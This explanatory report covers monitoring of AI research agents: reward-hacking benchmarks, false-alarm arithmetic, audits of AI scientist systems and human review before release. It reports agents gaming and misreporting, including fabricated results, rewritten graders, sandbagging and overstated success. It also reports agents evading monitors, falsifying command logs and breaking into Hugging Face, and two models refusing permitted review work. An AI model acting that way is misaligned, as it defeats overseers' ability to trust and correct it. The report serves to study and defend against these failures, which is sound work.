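Some monitors look for one specific thing. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the judge in PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, searches the logs for forbidden web addresses. The detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks for values that match the correct answer but appear in no program output and in nothing the agent read. On 97 tasks, the worst model obtained its answers without doing the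 work in half of its runs, including 10 of the 21 that the benchmark had recorded as passes.

A monitor also needs a rule for doubtful cases. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on a model for office work, confirms reward hacking only if a specific action can be linked to manipulation of the evaluation. Ordinary mistakes don't count, and a case with missing evidence goes to a person.

### An audit of two AI scientists

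Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much reading the records adds to reading the final paper. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a study, run the experiments and write it up. They invented a task because the underlying models might have memorised any public dataset. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

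They looked for four faults:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick 4 of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.
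- **Training on test data.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Neither system did this. But both sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own, and the finished papers did not always disclose it.
- **Misusing metrics.** The systems could report two equally valid metrics, which the researchers had arranged to disagree. Neither system deliberately chose the more flattering one, but their choices were arbitrary. They depended, for example, on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics.
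- **Selecting by test score.** The researchers took five experiments from a system's log and reversed their test scores, so that the best experiment by training and validation results now had the worst test score. Both systems still favoured experiments with high test scores when they chose what to report.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model decide whether a project contained a fault. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The logs helped most with faults in the agent's choices, since a paper that reports one experiment looks the same whether the agent ran one or fifty. The code helped most when the program didn't do what the paper described.

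The judge was still wrong about one project in four. The two systems also ran on models that are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said at a 2026 conference that the faults took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously".

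### HackBench

A monitor that suspects a run should also be able to point to the evidence. Li and colleagues, at Meta's research laboratory FAIR and several universities, built HackBench to test this. It contains 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, and the monitor has to name the exact commands that constitute reward hacking. The hacks are of eight kinds:

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
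|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Creates fake or duplicated results | Writes result files that report a perfect score |
| Grader hijack | Alters the evaluator or software it relies on | Makes the grader keep the best seed instead of averaging |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data to train, select or predict | Adds the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves bad results out of the report | Reports the best saved version of a model when the task requires the last |
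| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the data, model or evaluation for an easier one | Evaluates with a smaller model and a rewritten metric |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from older methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data | Forces the predictions to match the test set's even split between classes |
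| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the score measures | Returns dummy text in a speed test, which raises the speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

Li and colleagues treat the last two kinds as task-specific and the other six as general, but whether a general kind counts as a hack can also depend on the task's rules. Reporting the best saved version of a model is ordinary practice if the developer chose it using validation data. The example in the table is a hack only because the task required the final version.

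The records come from 13 tasks, including Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 as the agents. In early trials, the agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and then in only a few ways. The researchers therefore collected 41 records with natural hacks and made 128 more by inserting hacks into real records:

1. They took an existing record.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out one of the eight kinds of hack.
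3. The same model changed any later output that the hack would have affected. If the inserted command changed a score, for example, the new score appeared wherever the agent printed it afterwards.

Two other models checked that each insertion was a genuine hack and that the record was still consistent. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

The median record has 264 commands and over a million characters, and only one of its commands is a hack. But the records vary widely, and one contains 383 hacking commands.

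For each record, the benchmark compares the commands that the monitor flagged with the correct list:

precision = hacking commands flagged ÷ all commands flagged

recall = hacking commands flagged ÷ all hacking commands

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a record contains one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with two other commands. Precision is then 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. If the monitor flags only a non-hacking command, all three are zero. The table gives averages over the 169 records, in per cent.

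| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

GLM-5.2, which wrote the inserted hacks, was the worst at finding hacks.

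These scores understate a monitor's usefulness in one respect. A monitor that flags the wrong command in a bad record scores zero, but a person who followed up the alarm might still find the real hack nearby. However, every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on a clean run. A monitor that flagged something in every record would lose precision for naming the wrong commands, but its score wouldn't show that it also flags clean runs.

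The selection of records may also have affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did the first screening for natural hacks, so any it overlooked are missing from the benchmark. In the inserted cases, the researchers left the agent's later commands unchanged, so the agent presumably carries on as if nothing had happened. An agent that had actually hacked might refer back to the hack, making it easier for the monitor to detect.

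### False alarms on honest runs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used records that included honest runs. The records came from MALT, METR's (2025) collection of 10,919 run records from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People had labelled some of the records for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave five models roughly the same prompt METR had used. METR's original tests had included two of these models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other three were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

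When the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest runs, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because METR had told models to sabotage a task and then edited that instruction out of their reasoning.

In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 found that its program shared a software library with the grader, so it changed the scoring function to pass every submission. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every answer as correct. All five monitors caught this. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the best monitor on HackBench, but both models refused to review the records.

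A November 2026 news report, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, appears to describe the same study. It states that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and that monitors would produce 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Both figures can be true if misbehaviour is rare. For example, a monitor that catches 98% of bad runs and flags 5% of honest ones would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of runs were bad.

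The 98% is far higher than any result on HackBench, but the monitors had an easier task. They only had to decide whether a record contained misbehaviour, whereas HackBench requires monitors to identify the exact commands. Li and colleagues also cite research suggesting that earlier benchmarks overstate how well monitors perform, because those benchmarks use short records and few kinds of hack.

### When few records are bad

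The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many runs are honest. Take a project with 1,601 records, of which 2.4% contain reward hacking. These figures come from Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 35 | 4 | 39 |
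| Honest | 78 | 1,484 | 1,562 |
| All records | 113 | 1,488 | 1,601 |

Only 31% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor is right about 95% of the records. In general, if a share p of the records is bad, the monitor catches a share r of them, and it flags a share f of the honest ones:

share of alarms that are real = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

If 60% of the runs were bad, as in BaitBench with the score-only instructions, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. This partly explains why the detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* looked so precise when researchers checked its results by hand. All 49 of its flags on the worst model were confirmed, but that model had cheated in half of its runs. Outside benchmarks, low rates are common. Zhang found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of sessions and evading oversight in about 2%, though some sessions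 may have had both.

If 2.4% of records are bad, the monitor must flag no more than 0.25% of honest runs for 90% of its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes many honest records. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested a detector that caught 36 of 38 planted cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 clean ones. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 15%, which would mean between 8 and 237 false alarms among the 1,562 honest records in the example.

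How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged runs. If the loop automatically rejects them all, it discards two honest runs for each dishonest one. If a person reviews them at 20 minutes each, the review takes 38 hours, compared with 534 hours to read all 1,601 records, but it misses the four dishonest runs that the monitor didn't flag.

Hall and Thompson conclude that monitors are not yet suitable where nearly every case has to be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort that estimate. In the example, the monitor flags 7.0% of the records. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, (7.0 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), correctly gives 2.4%. If the developer believes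 the false-alarm rate is 6%, the same calculation gives 1.2%, half the true figure.

Developers can count the bad runs a monitor misses by testing it on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarises Roth and colleagues' argument that reading records afterwards is an unreliable way to study reward hacking. In tasks like their games with planted solution files, a program can verify whether the agent cheated, and developers can compare its results with the monitor's. The count covers only the planted kind of cheating.

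Reading long records can also be expensive. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, METR had to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. It used language models for most of the reading and spent roughly $400,000. METR warned that these models may have made errors it had not caught. GPT-5.6 Sol in particular often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

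### How agents can learn to avoid the monitor

An agent's reasoning can be the most revealing part of the record, since agents such as o3 often write down what they are about to do. But an agent can carry out a plan without mentioning it in its reasoning. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision, and an agent may cheat without noticing, as some apparently did in BaitBench.

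The reasoning becomes less informative if developers train the agent to avoid the monitor's alarms. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 for doing a task honestly and 1.0 for cheating, minus 1.0 if the monitor catches it. If the agent writes its plan to cheat in its reasoning, the monitor catches it 90% of the time, so the reward averages 0.1. If the agent cheats without mentioning it, the monitor can check only the commands and catches it 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7, more than for honest work. Training reinforces whatever gets the most reward, so it can teach the agent to keep cheating but stop writing about it, and developers could mistake the drop in alarms for a drop in cheating.

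In this example, raising the penalty to 1.5 would reduce the payoff from silent cheating to 0.55, making honest work the better choice. But if the agent found a method that the monitor caught only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others at OpenAI as showing that monitoring an agent's reasoning can catch reward hacking but is fragile if training optimises against the monitor. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, said that models may be learning during training to evade monitors because that is the most efficient way to get the reward. He said the problem was "mainly theoretical until recently", though this is an expert's assessment rather than a measurement.

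The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their actions. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reports that many already had the answers they needed, but mistakenly expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. According to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, some agents developed ways to make a command log show actions other than the ones they had taken. This shows that the commands in a record can be as unreliable as the reasoning, though it doesn't establish that training against a monitor caused the behaviour.

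A research loop can select for hacks that its monitor misses, even if nobody trains the agent. If the loop rejects flagged edits and lets the agent try again, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the score. A monitor that has an independent 90% chance of catching each version of a hack has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten versions. The real figure could be lower because the versions would probably resemble each other, but an agent that reads the monitor's explanations can also work out what to change. A developer can avoid this by withholding the verdicts from the agent until the session ends, or by reserving a second monitor that plays no part in the loop.

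The log also needs protection. Gans and Holden argue that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. In their model, even rare audits can deter misconduct if the penalty is large enough and the agent can't predict which runs the auditor will check or destroy the evidence. For a research loop, that means recording every command and output from outside the agent's workspace, in files the agent has no permission to change.

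## What human inspection adds, and the decision to deploy

Every automatic check compares a loop's results with something that a person wrote down, such as a test, a rule or a monitor's prompt. If the developer left something they wanted out of all of these, a useless result can pass every check. The gomoku score, for example, counted wins even if the program ignored its neural network. The main argument for human inspection is that only the people who set the goal can say whether a result is what they wanted.

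People have to define the goal, but that doesn't make them good at noticing when a result misses it, and they overlook a great deal. Once the gomoku developer had seen the trick, a program could check for it. A language model can also predict many wishes that nobody wrote down, because most developers want similar things.

### What reviewers overlook

Studies of scientific peer review give some idea of how many errors human reviewers catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises one in which 203 reviewers found, on average, about a third of a paper's ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine, and a short training course helped only modestly. If each reader independently finds a third of the errors, two readers together find 56% and three find 70%. Real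 teams probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

AI reviewers that can open the code find different errors from human reviewers. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), they found programs that ran without an error message but computed the wrong quantity, and results typed into a report that didn't match the program's output. The human reviewers had raised neither problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) quotes a scientist who was impressed that an AI reviewer noticed a manuscript claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test when the code ran 68 fixed ones.

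AI reviewers miss problems too. When agents reviewed 72 student research projects, they reliably caught faults in the code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. In an audit of 340 statistical claims, an agent and a human agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes. For a research loop, this suggests having software do most of the checking of code against claims, and having people judge whether the result is worth having.

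### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact published case studies of three research loops. In each run, a handful of Claude worker agents received a task and a description of the metric. Workers submitted each finding as a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) with a hypothesis and a result. An evaluator scored each submission and posted the score on a leaderboard, and the workers could read each other's submissions. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The team calls the leaderboard metric "held out", but the workers acted on its scores, so they were validation scores.

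One task was to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing members of a bundle. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the workers had stayed focused and done valuable work. A closer look showed that one worker had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had called the public metric uninformative and optimised directly for the leaderboard. A third had decided that the leaderboard score was mostly noise, and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping for a lucky result.

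Arcadia's team thinks these instances of cheating were minor and did not spoil the run. They worry more about why the researcher missed them. Someone who already has an idea of how a run went will probably ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In another run, the workers had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The backdoor had to survive further training without damaging the model's other abilities. The workers' methods reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so their scores no longer showed which method was better. The workers then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to install backdoors that random further training did not remove.

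Arcadia's team calls this by far the most successful of the three runs, and suggests that the workers did better research because they could no longer improve their score. A repeat with one fewer worker had much the same result. The explanation is plausible, but both runs had the same saturated metric, so they don't show what the workers would have done with a harder one. The workers were also still optimising numbers, though ones they had chosen themselves.

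Checking the work was difficult because the workers' descriptions became harder to follow as the run went on. One late title referred to a "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". As a remedy, the developer whose agent reseeded its polygon program has suggested that the agent submit written instructions. A separate agent would build the solution from them, and the loop would score that solution. Instructions clear enough for the second agent should also be clear enough for a person, unless the two agents share jargon.

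The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who use it. A language model judged the post. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and order of sentences. The workers had worked out how the judge scored, concluded that its scores were noisy, and repeatedly resubmitted the same text to get a higher one. When the researchers asked for better research, the workers kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

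A second attempt used a different Claude model and ran for 16 hours instead of 6, without intervention, but it ended the same way. The team acknowledges that it may have encouraged the cheating by deciding the post's conclusion in advance, since the workers could have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

### Questions in the middle of a run

Arcadia's team found much of this behaviour with check-ins. Partway through a run, the team copies a worker's conversation and asks the copy what it is working on. A language model then rates how well the worker's stated goal and behaviour match the researcher's intention, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). If the rating drops suddenly, the researcher knows which part of the record to read. The team can also run check-ins after the session has ended.

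Check-ins can also reveal good work. The researcher had dismissed the second blog-post run entirely, but the ratings pointed to stretches of real research. One worker restarted with an empty context, stopped resubmitting other workers' posts and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a research website, to analyse. It went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place. Other workers used outside AI models to test their claims. By relying on overall impressions, the researchers had missed cheating in a run that seemed to go well and useful work in one that seemed to fail.

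The answers are still self-reports, so a worker can lie, as Arcadia's team notes, or be honestly mistaken about its own behaviour. The question can also shape the answer. For example, asking whether a worker would act differently without competition suggests that competition is the problem. The worker's submissions are better evidence, because ten nearly identical ones in a row are suspicious whatever the worker says about them. A team can test its check-ins by counting how often a worker gets a high rating in the middle of such a series.

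### Human direction in AutoBenchmark

People can also contribute before and during a run. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with AutoBenchmark, their loop in which an agent writes benchmarks meant to be hard for other agents. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, guided by its own scores on the tasks and those of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Two other models, Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, tested the results without influencing the loop. A version of the benchmark could win only if it also passed five quality checks.

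The agent got either no direction, a single sentence about what to measure, or a detailed specification with source material that a person had chosen. The table shows scores for Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if a reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. Lower scores are better because they mean harder tasks.

| Direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
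|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own topic | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed, with sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Li and colleagues also built Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Across the two benchmarks, detailed direction lowered the scores of Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron by 28 to 46.5 points compared with no direction. A single sentence of direction had little effect on these models' scores on Rebuttal Bench, but lowered scores by up to 13.8 points on Graveyard Bench.

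Advice during a run also helped. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make training worse, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions: set tasks that take hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by how the program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the advised branch and 88.1 on the best version from the unadvised branch. Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively.

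The undirected results come from one run on a topic the agent picked, so the comparison mixes the effect of direction with the effect of the topic. Comparing one-sentence direction with detailed direction on Rebuttal Bench avoids this problem, and the gap is still 32 to 42 points for the three weaker models. But the detailed version also came with sources, which may have mattered more than the instructions. On Graveyard Bench, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, scored lower with detailed direction (84.4) than with one sentence (90.7).

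Difficulty is also only a proxy for a good benchmark, and Muse Spark both wrote the tasks and checked their quality. The checks were still useful. In one run they rejected the hardest version so far, which scored 47.4, because it failed the feasibility check. The loop went back to an earlier version and later produced one that scored 43.5 and passed every check.

### Inspecting papers that agents wrote

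Agent-written papers are a good test of what inspection adds, because no evaluator can reliably score a research paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers in a system called ResearchArena, at about $9 each. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, close to the weighted average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

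However, the same AI reviewer could hardly tell good human-written papers from bad ones. It scored accepted conference papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. When agents could also inspect the code and logs, they scored the 117 papers 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on average. Two of the researchers then examined each paper together with its files. The table shows the percentage of papers with each fault.

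| Fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5 | 31 | 77 |
| False or incorrect references | 8 | 36 | 72 |
| Too few experiments | 41 | 26 | 82 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers met the standard of a top venue. Codex rarely misreported anything, but many of its papers had too little evidence, which a monitor that checks only for cheating would miss. The researchers had the AI reviews while they worked, so the study doesn't show what they would have found without them.

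Software could do part of this work, such as comparing reported numbers with result files. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that some false numbers in agents' papers are real results attributed to the wrong experiment. A program that only searches the logs for each number would find these and accept them.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by agents to do machine-learning research, in which the agents repeatedly declared success when their experiments had failed. In one attempt, a coding error fed the program zeros instead of real rewards, so part of the model learned nothing, and the baseline scored 95% below established results. The agent still reported that it had confirmed its hypothesis. An automated evaluator caught this failure. In the attempt that led to a published paper, degenerate output went unnoticed until a person intervened.

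Trehan and Chopra trace these mistakes to evaluators that read the agents' reports instead of the raw logs. A developer can correct that without adding a human reviewer. Their four attempts also used 2025 models, so they provide little evidence of how often current agents make the same mistakes.

People had more to contribute when they knew the research question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

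An AI reviewer inside the project had already raised many of the same faults, such as hand-picked test cases, and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The authors could identify which faults were fatal. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred way of answering the questions, which may have made them harsher. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

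Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the run records, perhaps because the agents had no numerical score to exploit. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The largest of these studies followed 936 agents from 35 laboratories for 12 weeks in 2026, during which they published 936 papers and reviewed each other's work. Times Higher Education reports that reviews based on the manuscript alone often missed errors in the code, and that running the code and data caught flaws these reviews had missed. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, adds that reviewers ran the code to test important criticisms in 156 cases, and the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of them. These cases had already attracted criticism,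 so the share for all 936 papers could be much lower.

Language models also rated the agents' papers as more rigorous than comparable human papers, but they judged the text, the kind of review that had missed the errors. Agents ran the code in this study, so the improvement came from running it, not from having a person run it.

### What to read when time is short

A person who can't read every run record can start with whatever is quickest to check and most likely to reveal a useless result:

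1. Model outputs. Put outputs from the baseline and the final version side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the better one. If the versions are equally good, a reader will prefer the final one in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. Some of the prompts should test abilities the metric doesn't cover. With Codex's table of stored compiler outputs, trying one new program would probably have exposed the problem.
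2. The largest gains, then the latest. A sudden jump may come from an exploit, as it did in the gomoku loop, and late gains are more likely to be luck. Agents' own notes on these changes are worth reading too. In two of the four cases of gaming in *Infinity Machine* (2026), the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores.
3. Near-duplicate submissions. A program can group submissions by how similar they are. A long series that differs only in its seeds suggests that the agent is searching for luck.
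4. Constants in the code. These include lookup tables, long numbers, fixed seeds and strings copied from the tests. A program can list every constant that changed, and a person can ask what each one is for. The hard-coded verse ids in the Quran study were easy to find this way.
5. A random sample of everything else. This is the only step that doesn't depend on what the reader already suspects, so it could have corrected the impressions that misled Arcadia's researchers.

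The random sample is good at finding common problems. If 10% of records contain a fault that the reader would recognise, a sample of 30 includes at least one such record 96% of the time. If only 2.4% contain it, which was the rate of detected cheating in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, the sample includes none 48% of the time. Reading 30 records at 20 minutes each takes ten hours.

A developer can plant errors to estimate what share of real ones a reader misses. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted 36 errors in an agent-written paper to test whether an AI auditor helps people find them. If a reader finds 12 of the 36, they have probably missed about two real errors of a similar kind for every one they found.

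### The decision to release

After the tests and the reading, someone has to decide whether to use the final version. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a change is worth B if it is sound and costs L if it has a hidden fault, and the probability of such a fault is q. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if

(1 − q) × B > q × L, or q < B ÷ (B + L)

If B is $50,000 and L is $400,000, q has to be below 11%.

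The loop-written changes to Liquid, Shopify's template engine, are relatively easy to judge by this standard. The goal is to produce the same pages in less time, so a reviewer can render a large collection of real templates with the old and new code and compare the output byte by byte. The collection should include malformed templates, because the faster code may skip a check that only malformed templates trigger.

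The reviewer also has to decide whether the extra speed justifies code that may be harder to maintain. The reported 53% improvement was in parsing and rendering. If those steps took 10% of the time needed to deliver a page, halving their time would cut the total by only 5%.

A new language model has no such reference output, since it will answer many questions differently from the old one even if nothing is wrong. The developer can instead release it in stages, starting with, say, 1% of users, and keep the old model running as a fallback. If the service handles a million requests a day, the first stage covers 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 then has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, though someone still has to recognise it. Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which measurements would stop the release,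 since it is tempting to explain away a bad figure afterwards.

Releasing the model in stages limits the loss. If the first stage exposes the fault after 5% of the damage, L falls from $400,000 to $20,000, and the release is worthwhile up to a q of 71%. This works only for faults that show up early and that the developer can undo. Switching back to the old model doesn't retract dangerous instructions that the new one has already given to a user. If the new model has labelled training data or become the starting point for another loop, its faults may survive in other models, so the developer needs a record of everything built from each version.

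Some harm occurs before anyone considers releasing a system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

A safety case for a research loop might claim that the agents can't reach outside systems. The evidence could include the network settings and the results of a test in which a skilled person tried to reach those systems from inside the loop. The case would also state its assumptions, for example that no approved tool can forward a request to the internet, so that critics know what to challenge.

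The developer who wants to start the run usually writes the case for it and can choose favourable evidence, just as an agent can report only its best experiments. The reviewer should therefore be someone who can see the raw records and has the authority to refuse. Approval should lapse when its assumptions change. A case for five-minute experiments with one agent would not cover the same loop with a stronger agent, a new tool or a week of unattended running.
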